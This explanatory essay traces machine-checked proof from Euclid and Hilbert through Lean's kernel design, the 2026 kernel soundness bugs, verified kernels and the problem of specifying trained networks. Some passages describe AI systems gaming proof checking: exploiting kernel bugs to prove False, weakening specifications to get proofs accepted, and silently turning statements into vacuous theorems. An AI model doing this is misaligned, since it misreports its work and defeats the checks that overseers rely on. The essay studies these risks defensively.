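# Machine-checked proof and the safety of learned AI systems

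## Axioms, proofs and trained networks

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument in which a computer program has checked every step. The argument starts from axioms, which are statements that its author accepts without proof, and ends at a theorem. Mathematicians check long arguments this way because human referees miss errors, and engineers do it for software whose failure would be expensive or dangerous. Some AI researchers want to extend the practice to AI systems, because a proof would cover every case that falls under its theorem, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried.

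Unlike ordinary software, whose behaviour programmers write down, AI systems get their behaviour from training on data. What a proof can establish about such a system depends first on what a proof is. This is easiest to see in geometry, because it has the oldest surviving large body of proofs and readers have had more than two thousand years to find the gaps in them.

### Euclid's first proposition

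Euclid put together the *Elements* around 300 BC, in thirteen books. Book I opens with definitions, such as that of a circle as a figure whose boundary is everywhere the same distance from its centre. Five postulates follow. The first three allow one to draw a straight line between any two points, extend a straight line, and draw a circle with any centre and radius. The fourth is that all right angles are equal. The fifth, the parallel postulate, is that if a line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines meet on that side when extended far enough. Next come five "common notions" about quantities in general, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Modern readers call both the postulates and the common notions axioms. Everything after them is a proposition, which Euclid has to derive from what came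 before.

Proposition I.1 constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment AB. Clark University's *Proposition 1*, a page from an annotated online edition, lists the justification for each step, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Draw the circle with centre A that passes through B (postulate 3).
2. Draw the circle with centre B that passes through A (postulate 3).
3. Take a point C where the circles cross.
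4. Draw the lines CA and CB (postulate 1).
5. AC equals AB, since both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals BA, since both are radii of the second (definition of a circle).
6. AC and BC both equal AB, so they equal each other (common notion 1), and the triangle is equilateral.

Step 3 has no justification. No postulate guarantees that the circles cross, although anyone who draws the picture sees that they do. Only the fifth postulate yields a new point of intersection, and it is about straight lines.

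On an ordinary reading, Euclid's postulates do not guarantee that the two circles meet. Consider a plane whose only points are those with rational coordinates (fractions of whole numbers), and let A be (0,0) and B be (1,0). The circles have the equations x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives x = 1/2, hence y² = 3/4, so the circles would have to cross at height √3/2 above or below the line. But √3 is irrational, so the rational plane has no such point and the circles never meet. Euclid's postulates still hold there. A line through two rational points has a rational equation, two such lines that cross do so at a rational point, and one can still draw a circle around any point through any other. Each circle still has infinitely many points, some of them arbitrarily close together, as the Ohio State University exercise sheet *A Rational World?* asks students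 to show.

A person could accept all five of Euclid's postulates and deny Proposition I.1 without contradiction, so the proposition can't be proved from those postulates alone. To make it provable, *Proof-checking Euclid* (Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk, 2017) adds the axiom that if one circle has a point inside another circle and also a point outside it, then the two circles have a point in common.

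As early as the first century BC, the Epicurean philosopher Zeno of Sidon objected to a different step in Euclid's Proposition I.1. The proof doesn't rule out that the lines AC and BC run together for a stretch before they reach C, in which case the triangle they enclose has two sides shorter than AB. According to Clark University, the objection is sound and the ancient reply to it is faulty.

Some philosophers think the modern complaint about point C misunderstands how Greek geometry worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* endorses Kenneth Manders's 2008 argument that Euclid's diagrams were part of the proof and had their own rules. A geometer could read off the diagram facts that survive a slight distortion of the drawing, such as two circles crossing, but never exact facts, such as two lengths being equal. On this account, Euclid was entitled to read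 C off the diagram. Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2022) disagree in *On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid's Elements book I*. They argue that the same drawing can represent circles that meet and, in the rational plane, circles that don't, so it cannot show whether they meet. The dispute matters little in practice for machine checking, because a checking program works on text alone and whatever the diagram contributed has to be added as an axiom.

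Euclid's proofs relied heavily on their diagrams. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) notes that Propositions I.42 and I.45 use intersection points whose existence depends on the parallel postulate. Euclid invokes the postulate for this purpose in I.44 but not in the other two. Beeson and colleagues rebuilt Book I for two proof-checking programs and needed 235 theorems to cover Euclid's 48 propositions. They call Euclid's proof of I.9, which bisects an angle, fatally flawed, partly because two points that look separate in the figure can coincide. Once they had supplied a missing definition, every proposition in Book I turned out to be true. But the propositions did not all follow from Euclid's listed assumptions, and a proof establishes only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions.

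### Hilbert's axioms and formal proof

In 1899 the German mathematician David Hilbert published a new set of axioms for geometry, meant to keep proofs from relying on diagrams. *The Foundations of Geometry* (1950), the English edition of that work, begins with three undefined kinds of object, called points, straight lines and planes. Five groups of axioms (connection, order, parallels, congruence and continuity) state how these objects relate. The order axioms in particular state facts that Euclid took from diagrams. One of them is that a line that crosses one side of a triangle without passing through a corner must also cross another side.

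The congruence axioms require that any segment can be laid off from any point along any line. This one requirement excludes the rational plane, because the diagonal of a unit square has length √2 and the horizontal axis has no rational point at that distance from the origin. It also allows an equilateral triangle ABC to be constructed without circles. Suppose AB has length 1. A right triangle with legs 1 and 1 has a hypotenuse of √2, and one with legs 1 and √2 has a hypotenuse of √3. Half of that length, laid off at a right angle from the midpoint of AB, ends at C. This construction relies on Pythagoras's theorem and so on the parallel axiom. Błaszczyk and Petiurenko report from work by the geometer Robin Hartshorne that, without the parallel axiom, Proposition I.1 no longer follows from the axioms of connection, order and congruence.

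Even all five groups of Hilbert's axioms do not guarantee that two circles meet wherever a drawing shows them meeting. In the French edition, Hilbert added an "axiom of completeness", which forbids adding points, lines or planes to the system if the enlarged system would still obey the other axioms. With this axiom, the points of a line correspond one to one with the real numbers, leaving no gaps.

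The larger change was that the words in a proof no longer had to mean anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* quotes a letter in which Hilbert remarks that his "points" could be a system made up of love, law and chimney-sweeps, and Pythagoras's theorem would be true of them as long as they satisfied the axioms. Because a proof in this style doesn't depend on what a point is, it can be written as a formal proof, which is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. One such rule is that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". Checking a line means comparing patterns of symbols, which a small program such as the kernel of a proof assistant can do.

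The logician Gottlob Frege, to whom Hilbert wrote that letter, thought the approach was confused. For Frege, an axiom was a true thought about a definite subject. He believed that changing what "point" means changes the subject, so a result about pairs of numbers proves nothing about points in space. Mathematicians adopted Hilbert's approach, but Frege had noticed a real problem. If a proof doesn't depend on what its words mean, someone has to check separately that they mean what the reader supposes.

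### Whether the axioms hold of anything

For centuries mathematicians tried to derive the parallel postulate from Euclid's other assumptions. In the 1830s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently became convinced that this was impossible and worked out a geometry in which the postulate fails. Felix Klein and Henri Poincaré later confirmed that it was impossible by building models of the new geometry within Euclidean geometry. They reinterpreted "straight line" so that the parallel postulate was false but all the other axioms were true, much as Proposition I.1 fails in the rational plane. Any contradiction in the new geometry would therefore imply one in Euclid's.

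The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less in Bolyai and Lobachevsky's. Both results are theorems, and they do not conflict because each is conditional on a different set of axioms. All theorems are conditional in this way. A proof of T from axioms A₁ to Aₙ establishes that the axioms together imply T. Concluding that T is true of a particular thing requires separate grounds for believing that the axioms are true of it.

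A proof therefore cannot establish which geometry physical space has. In *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, Einstein (1921) said of mathematical propositions in general that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". To connect the axioms to the world, he added the proposition that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways Euclidean geometry allows. Geometry with that addition, which he called "practical geometry", is a natural science, and measurement can show that it is wrong.

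Poincaré had held that an experiment only ever tests geometry and the laws of physics together, because real rods bend and expand with heat. A physicist who wants to keep Euclidean geometry can therefore always change the physics instead. Einstein conceded that Poincaré was right in principle but maintained that physics at that stage still had to treat rods and clocks as basic. On both views, the choice of geometry is tested by experience.

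Cosmologists are still collecting that experience. They describe the large-scale curvature of space by a number Ω_K, which is zero if space is flat in Euclid's sense. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines a survey of distant galaxies and quasars with measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang. It reports a value of 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which is about two standard errors from zero and which it considers consistent with flatness. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that recent data mildly favour a positive value, while the Planck satellite's 2018 measurements of the afterglow, taken alone, had suggested a negative one. The estimate may well change again, but no value of Ω_K would refute a theorem in the *Elements*.

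### A trained network as a mathematical object

A neural network is a function f that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each of a thousand possible labels. It computes the output through layers of simple arithmetic. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer that could only compute weighted sums of its inputs plus constants.

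A network with two ReLUs is small enough to write out:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

For x below 0, both terms are zero, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first term is nonzero, so f(x) = x. Above 1, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1.

Developers set the weights of a real network with an optimisation procedure rather than by hand. They collect example inputs with the outputs they want, define a measure of error, and run the procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Then they freeze the weights. In ordinary software, a programmer starts from a requirement, such as that a valve must never open further than fully open, and writes a line of code to meet it. A trained network has no such line, because training only reduces the error on the examples. On other inputs, the network does whatever the final weights happen to produce.

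We can still prove theorems about the network, because fixing the weights makes f a definite mathematical function. For the two-ReLU network, the three cases worked out above prove that f(x) lies between 0 and 1 for every real number x. Testing could not establish this, since there are infinitely many inputs. A network with millions of ReLUs has far too many cases to write out, but the kind of statement to be proved is the same: for every input in some set X, the output lies in some set Y.

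The specification is the formal statement of the property to be proved, including all its definitions and assumptions. A program's specification can come from the requirement its author started with, but someone has to supply a trained network's specification separately, because the training examples are not a requirement and the weights do not contain one in readable form.

Now suppose that f controls a cooling valve on a boiler. The input x is how far the temperature has risen above its target, in units of ten degrees, and f(x) is how far the valve opens, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The theorem covers only f, but the deployed system also includes the software and the chip that compute f, the thermometer, the valve, the boiler, and the people who run and repair them.

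### Three separate questions

A claimed proof that an AI system is safe may be invalid, may prove a different statement from the one people wanted, or may rely on a mathematical model that doesn't match the real system. Any one of these problems can occur without the other two.

Euclid's error in Proposition I.1 was one of validity, which is the part machines handle best. A program that requires a reason for every line would have stopped at step 3.

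It is harder to notice that a statement is the wrong one, because a wrong statement can have a perfect proof. Beeson and colleagues met this problem in their work on Book I. Euclid's definition of parallel lines depends on the phrase "in the same plane", which Euclid never defined, so they had to complete the definition themselves. One candidate required that the two lines not meet and that both ends of the second lie on the same side of the first. They rejected it as clearly not what Euclid intended, because it treats the two lines differently, whereas Euclid found it obvious that if one line is parallel to another, the second is parallel to the first. The proof checkers would have accepted correct proofs about either notion. In the boiler example, the theorem that f(x) stays between 0 and 1 is also true of a network that outputs 0 for every input and so never opens the valve. An engineer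 who cares about overheating wants a different statement, for example that f(x) = 1 whenever x is at least 1. The two-ReLU network satisfies that statement too, but this doesn't follow from the first theorem.

Einstein argued that experience must settle whether a model matches the thing it describes. Suppose both theorems about the valve are correctly proved, but the thermometer sticks at the target temperature. The network receives x = 0 and returns 0, as the theorems allow, and the valve stays shut while the boiler overheats. Both theorems are still true, and someone has to inspect the thermometer to find the fault.

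## How a proof assistant checks a proof

Mathematicians and engineers write and check formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. These programs are large, so they have bugs. How much to trust their results depends on how much of their code must be correct. A very small theorem is enough to show how Lean keeps that part of the code small.

### One theorem, from statement to verdict

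A whole number is even if it is twice another whole number. In Lean, one can state and prove that the sum of two even numbers is even as follows:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It has two natural numbers, m and n, and two assumptions, hm and hn. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so hm is the assumption that m is twice some number a, and hn is the assumption that n is twice some number b. The conclusion is that m + n is twice some number c. The last three lines are the proof. They take a and b from the assumptions, use a + b as c, and finish with the distributive law, which Lean's library calls `Nat.mul_add`.

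Lean checks a proof by treating propositions as types. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, and a type checker catches mistakes such as adding a number to a name. In Lean, a proposition is also a type, and its values are its proofs. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some number has a property is a pair made up of a particular number and a proof that this number has the property. The proposition False is a type with no values. Deriving "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" means applying a function to an argument, and checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type.

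The three lines of proof are not yet such an expression. They are tactics, which are instructions to small programs that build the expression piece by piece. Another part of Lean, the elaborator, fills in what the author left out, for example that "+" here means addition of natural numbers. Together they produce a proof term, which looks like this when tidied up:

```
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun a ha =>
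    Exists.elim hn (fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b) E))
```

E stands for a longer expression that the `rw` tactic builds from ha, hb and the distributive law to prove m + n = 2 * (a + b).

The kernel now works out the type of this term. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, writes the core of Lean's logic as thirteen rules, and two of them do most of the work here. By the function rule, if e has type B whenever x has type A, then the function that takes x to e is a proof of "for every x of type A, B". By the application rule, if f is a proof of "for every x of type A, B" and t has type A, then f applied to t proves B with t in place of x. The check goes as follows:

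1. The kernel records m and n as natural numbers, and hm and hn as proofs of the two assumptions. The rest of the term has to prove that there is a c with m + n = 2 * c.
2. `Exists.elim` needs a proof that some number has a property, and a function that reaches the conclusion from any number with that property. The proof is hm. The kernel therefore records a as a number and ha as a proof of m = 2 * a, and goes on to the body of the function. It does the same with hn, b and hb.
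3. `Exists.intro` needs a number and a proof that it has the required property. The number is a + b. Putting it in place of c, the kernel finds that E has to prove m + n = 2 * (a + b).
4. The kernel works out the type of E by the same rules, finds that it matches, and accepts the theorem.

If the author had given a * b instead, E would have had to be a proof of m + n = 2 * (a * b). Its type would not have matched, so the kernel would have rejected the term.

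The kernel checks only the finished proof term, not the tactics that produced it. If a tactic is full of mistakes, or a language model writes the proof by trial and error, the worst outcome is a term that the kernel rejects. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel to get the logic right, along with what it depends on, such as the axioms, the compiler and the computer. Someone still has to check that the statement being proved is the right one.

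### Keeping the proof or only the theorem

Because Lean produces a complete proof term, a different program can check it again. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had this idea in the late 1960s, when he designed Automath, one of the first proof checkers. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), by Isabelle's developer Lawrence Paulson, explains that sceptics can write the checker themselves, so they have to trust only their own program and the logic.

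Stored proofs use a lot of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner had a proof assistant at Stanford running on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and the stored proofs filled its memory. Milner designed the next version, Edinburgh LCF, so that it didn't need to store proofs. The program has a data type for theorems, and the programming language allows only a small kernel to create values of that type. The kernel contains the axioms and one function for each rule of inference. One of these functions takes the theorem "P" and the theorem "if P then Q" and returns the theorem "Q". Code outside the kernel can call the functions in any order but has no other way to make a theorem, so any theorem in memory must have been proved, even though the program kept no record of the proof. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle follow this design.

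With either design, the kernel has to be small enough for people to examine. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* recounts a remark by the computer scientist J Moore, who helped write an early prover called NQTHM, that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together. Anyone who doubted those proofs would have had less to read by checking them directly.

Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that LCF is also the safer design. Lean and Rocq build complicated features into their kernels, such as general ways of defining data types and recursive functions. Those features have caused several soundness bugs, which are bugs that let a checker accept a false statement. Isabelle and the HOL systems start from a much simpler logic. Their developers constructed the same features from the basic rules, which was tedious, but a mistake in that construction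 cannot cause a contradiction because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues the other side in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He says a main advantage of proof terms is that the kernel can run in its own process, separate from whatever built the proof. The postmortem also describes the kind of case that Paulson had not seen. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several more. The independent checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can reject proofs that the first wrongly accepts, though Selsam was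 looking for bugs, so nanoda might not have been the first to flag a faulty proof from elsewhere.

Paulson's argument about complexity is stronger than his argument about storage. A simple kernel is easier to get right whether or not the system keeps its proofs. An LCF system can also produce proof terms. Roßkopf and Nipkow built a checker for Isabelle's proof terms, partly because Isabelle's kernel runs several threads at once for speed, which had once led to a soundness bug.

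### Euclid's Book I by machine

Beeson and colleagues checked their repaired version of Book I with both HOL Light, which follows Milner's design, and Coq, which stores proof terms. They wrote each proof once, in a plain text format meant to outlast both programs, and used scripts to translate it. Coq checked everything in about 90 seconds, and HOL Light took several minutes.

Writing the proofs out in full exposed other gaps besides the missing point C. In Proposition I.1, Euclid never showed that A, B and C form a triangle rather than all lying on one line. Proving this takes up the second half of the formal proof. Proposition I.7 is the claim that the tips of two triangles coincide if the triangles share a base, their other sides match, and both tips are on the same side of the base. Euclid's proof never uses the condition that the tips are on the same side, but without it the claim is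 false, since one triangle could be rotated about the base away from the other. Beeson and colleagues could prove I.7 only with perpendiculars, which Euclid constructs later, so they had to prove the early propositions in a different order. They also proved that all right angles are equal, which Euclid had assumed as his fourth postulate.

They found a worse mistake in their own axioms. Euclid compares areas by cutting figures up and pasting them together but doesn't state rules for it, so they wrote some. One rule allowed pasting two triangles into a four-sided figure with a dent. Another allowed cutting a triangle off a four-sided figure. If the figure was dented, that triangle could lie outside it, and "cutting it off" then made the remainder larger instead of smaller. Together the two rules led to a contradiction.

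Anything follows from a contradiction. In Lean, a function from False to any other proposition is easy to write because False has no values, so the function has no cases to handle. With the original rules, HOL Light and Coq would have accepted proofs of all 48 propositions and of their negations, without any fault in either kernel. Beeson and colleagues discovered the problem only because they also set out to prove that their axioms hold in the ordinary coordinate plane, and axioms that are all true of something cannot contradict each other. Beeson and colleagues then fixed the pasting rule so that it no longer allowed dents.

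To guard against misstated theorems, they compared their statements with ones that another team had formalised independently, and found only minor differences. They called each of the two proof assistants "perfectly reliable".

### The bugs of 2026

That confidence now looks too high. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean's designers had wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, and according to Carneiro nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 then added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, and these introduced some bugs.

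On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof. But it used a bug to prove False, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the conjecture, so it gave no evidence about the conjecture itself. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug.

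According to de Moura, the fault lay in how the kernel handles nested data types. The definition of a nested type refers to the type itself inside another type, as when a tree's branches form a list of trees. The kernel processes such a definition by generating a simpler helper type. If the definition contained a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type before the kernel had checked it. An author could therefore put an invalid expression in that position without the kernel checking it.

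Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel ignored, so it would have rejected an arbitrary invalid expression there. But the old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component from a structured value, nanoda did not check which type the expression named. The proof put an expression of this kind in that position, and both programs accepted the proof only because each had a bug.

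The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. The fix makes the kernel check the parameters before they disappear. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed the week before, after a report by Jeremy Chen. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. In the notice for the repaired version, Lean (2026) urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

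A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel, because its author had adapted that part of the code from the original. A second opinion is worth little if it comes from a copy. Separate authors can make the same mistake too. The September release notes from Lean (2026) describe three further ways to prove False, all of which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which pairs of expressions it had found equal and drew further conclusions from them, so its answers could depend on the order of the questions. Nanoda caught both of the exploits built on this.
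- The kernel sometimes treated a proposition as ordinary data, which let a proof extract information that the logic does not allow it to extract. Nanoda accepted the false proof as well.
- A 32-bit counter in Lean's memory management could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Kernels that don't run on Lean's own software were unaffected.

All of these bugs required deliberately constructed input. Ordinary Lean source code would not have triggered them; the elaborator, for example, would have stopped the July exploit before it reached the kernel. Some people suggested preventing programs from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could still write the compiled proof files by hand, and because the kernel should not depend on other software to refuse bad input.

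### Several kernels and a verified one

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean began to ship with four extra kernels in October 2026. They are nanoda, lean4lean, and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. A single command rechecks a project with all four and the official kernel.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel to be written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation under which everything in the collection is true. Beeson and colleagues used the same kind of argument when they interpreted their axioms in the coordinate plane. The proposition False is not true under any interpretation,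 so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The theorem rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz episode. To check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, con-leche needs about 69% as many machine instructions as the official kernel.

The proof is about con-leche's source code, though, and a compiler could introduce errors when it turns that code into a program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An error in one compiler is unlikely to appear in the other, so a proof that passes both kernels is fairly safe from compiler errors.

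Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Relying on that kernel is somewhat circular, because it is the one that turned out to have bugs. But a bug matters here only if this proof exploits it, and the known bugs needed carefully built input. The proof is also written in ordinary Lean, so the other kernels can check it. Still, nobody can verify every checker with another verified checker. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes an earlier project that approached the same problem with a series of eleven checkers. The first accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Each later checker accepts more convenient kinds of step, and the whole series rests on human judgement of the first.

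### What Gödel's second theorem leaves over

The consistency proof for con-leche also assumes that the set theory in which it builds the models is consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel published a result in 1931 that makes some such assumption unavoidable.

Let T be a set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can encode them as numbers, and claims about proofs become claims about numbers that T can express. One of these claims, Con(T), is that no proof from T ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). The argument goes roughly as follows:

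1. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is equivalent, within T, to "T does not prove G".
2. Suppose that T proves G. The proof is a finite object that T can check, so T also proves "T proves G". But that is equivalent to the negation of G, so T is inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. Step 2 uses only simple reasoning about strings of symbols, which T can reproduce. So T proves "if Con(T), then G".
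4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. By step 2, a consistent T cannot do that.

If Lean could prove, with no extra assumption, that con-leche never accepts a proof of False, it would in effect have proved its own consistency, because con-leche is meant to accept whatever Lean's logic can prove. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the assumption has to come from outside Lean. Carneiro's earlier consistency proof for Lean, whose approach con-leche follows, used ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with axioms for any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from below with the usual operations of set theory. One could prove that theory consistent in a stronger one, but the stronger theory would then need its own consistency proof. Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reassurance,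 because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent.

This remaining assumption is a minor concern in practice. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. If adding inaccessible cardinals did lead to one, the theorem about even numbers would survive, because its proof needs only elementary arithmetic and would work in a far weaker system. The same is true of most statements about a particular neural network, because the network is a finite calculation. The inconsistency that did occur was in rules that Beeson and colleagues had added. Anyone who adds axioms about sensors or boilers to a proof assistant runs the same risk, so Lean's documentation includes a check that reveals custom axioms and unfinished proofs.

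Bugs in the kernel are a more serious concern, and how serious depends on who wrote the proof. An honest author is very unlikely to hit one by accident. An AI system that its developers reward for every accepted proof has an incentive to find one, and the events of 2026 show that AI systems can. A careful recipient would write the statement separately, build the submitted proof in a sandbox, and run several up-to-date kernels on the result. Lean's comparator tool does most of this. According to Lean, it exports the proof from the sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that the theorem matches the one requested. The July exploit could still get past comparator, which then used only the official kernel. By August, comparator's public website ran nanoda by default.

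Proof size is now the main obstacle to checking everything several times. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than 13 million lines long, and another Lean project has passed 50 million. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects that large.

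## Fixing the specification before the proof

A kernel checks whether a proof proves the theorem its author declared, so someone has to state the theorem first. Without that statement, the kernel could only confirm that the proof proves some theorem.

A verdict therefore applies to one statement and one proof, and it lapses when the statement changes. For a trained network, the statement includes the weights, because the theorem is about the function that those weights define. Suppose that engineers retrain the boiler's valve network and one weight moves from 1 to 0.9:

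g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.9 × ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 2 this gives 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, which is above the setting for a fully open valve. The theorem that the output stays between 0 and 1 still holds for the old network f, but the same claim is false for g. Engineers need a new proof after any change to the weights, and in this case none exists. They also need a new proof if they change the required property. This is true even if they only relax it from "between 0 and 1" to "between −1 and 2", although that proof can be very short because it can start from the old theorem.

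Engineers must write the specification before the proof, but they can do it before or after training the network. They can't let the prover choose what to prove, because every network satisfies some statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, but their point doesn't depend on that.

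People also revise specifications for good reasons. A failed proof often reveals a missing assumption, such as an upper limit on a boiler's temperature reading. Engineers then add the assumption because it makes the proof succeed, but that isn't evidence that the assumption is true of the boiler.

### Rules that nobody can write

Suppose a car's camera delivers each image as three million numbers, and a network has to pick out the images that show a pedestrian. The obvious specification is that, for every image x, the network answers "pedestrian" exactly when x shows a pedestrian. Making this formal requires defining "x shows a pedestrian" in terms of those numbers. The definition would have to include a person half hidden behind a van and exclude a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers train a network on examples. If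 they had one that a computer could evaluate quickly, they could use it instead of the network.

Not every learned system has this problem. Nobody can write down a rule for finding mathematical proofs either, and the language models that now find them learned to do so from data. But these models have an exact specification for their output, because a kernel can check a proof, which is much easier than finding one. Deciding whether a pedestrian label is right, however, is the same problem as labelling the image.

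Engineers can still state some properties without the definition. With a labelled photograph, they can state a theorem about one input. They can cover many more inputs by requiring that a slight change in brightness never changes the label, but a network that is consistently wrong can meet that requirement. If they used a second network as the definition, a proof would show only that the two networks agree.

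Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, sees a similar difficulty in ordinary software and thinks it grows as the software gets closer to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engine has a simple, definable job, but there is no formula for a good seat. Particular properties of an interface can be proved, but Keles considers it hopeless to call the whole interface verified.

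### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even where a definition is available, people get statements wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, shows in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how easy it is to misstate this. The faulty version amounts to:

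```
∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as grammatical, but any attempt to prove it will fail, so someone will probably notice the mistake.

A proof can succeed without revealing that the specification is too weak. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, with no entry larger than a later one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two entries to compare. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input would exclude that program, but would still allow one that turns the list 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The specification must also require each value to occur the same number of times in both lists, so that each input has exactly one acceptable output.

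A theorem can also be vacuous, which means that it is true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests how well AI models turn informal mathematics into Lean. The benchmark includes deliberate mistakes, such as the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model called Kimina wrote:

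```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The informal claim is about a real number x of roughly 1.46. Kimina made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The assumption h is therefore contradictory, and Lean can derive 51 or any other number from it. Silent corrections of this kind appeared in every specially trained model tested on the benchmark. The models that were best at translating correct statements made these corrections most often.

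Assumptions that each look reasonable can contradict one another. Suppose an engineer assumes that the boiler's reading x starts at 0, rises by at most 0.1 a minute, and reaches 2 within ten minutes. In ten minutes it can rise by at most 1, so no boiler meets all three assumptions, and one can prove from them both that the valve opens and that it stays shut.

The definitions can also contain mistakes. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional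 groups.

According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved it. That inference is reasonable for this theorem, because if one of the groups were defined wrongly, a real group would probably be missing from the list and the statement would be false. Software specifications rarely have this protection, since leaving out a requirement makes a specification easier to satisfy.

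Sometimes the formal statement differs from the advertised one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 that have Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect problems in the rest, but points out that nobody has checked them all yet.

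### When the prose and the Lean proof differ

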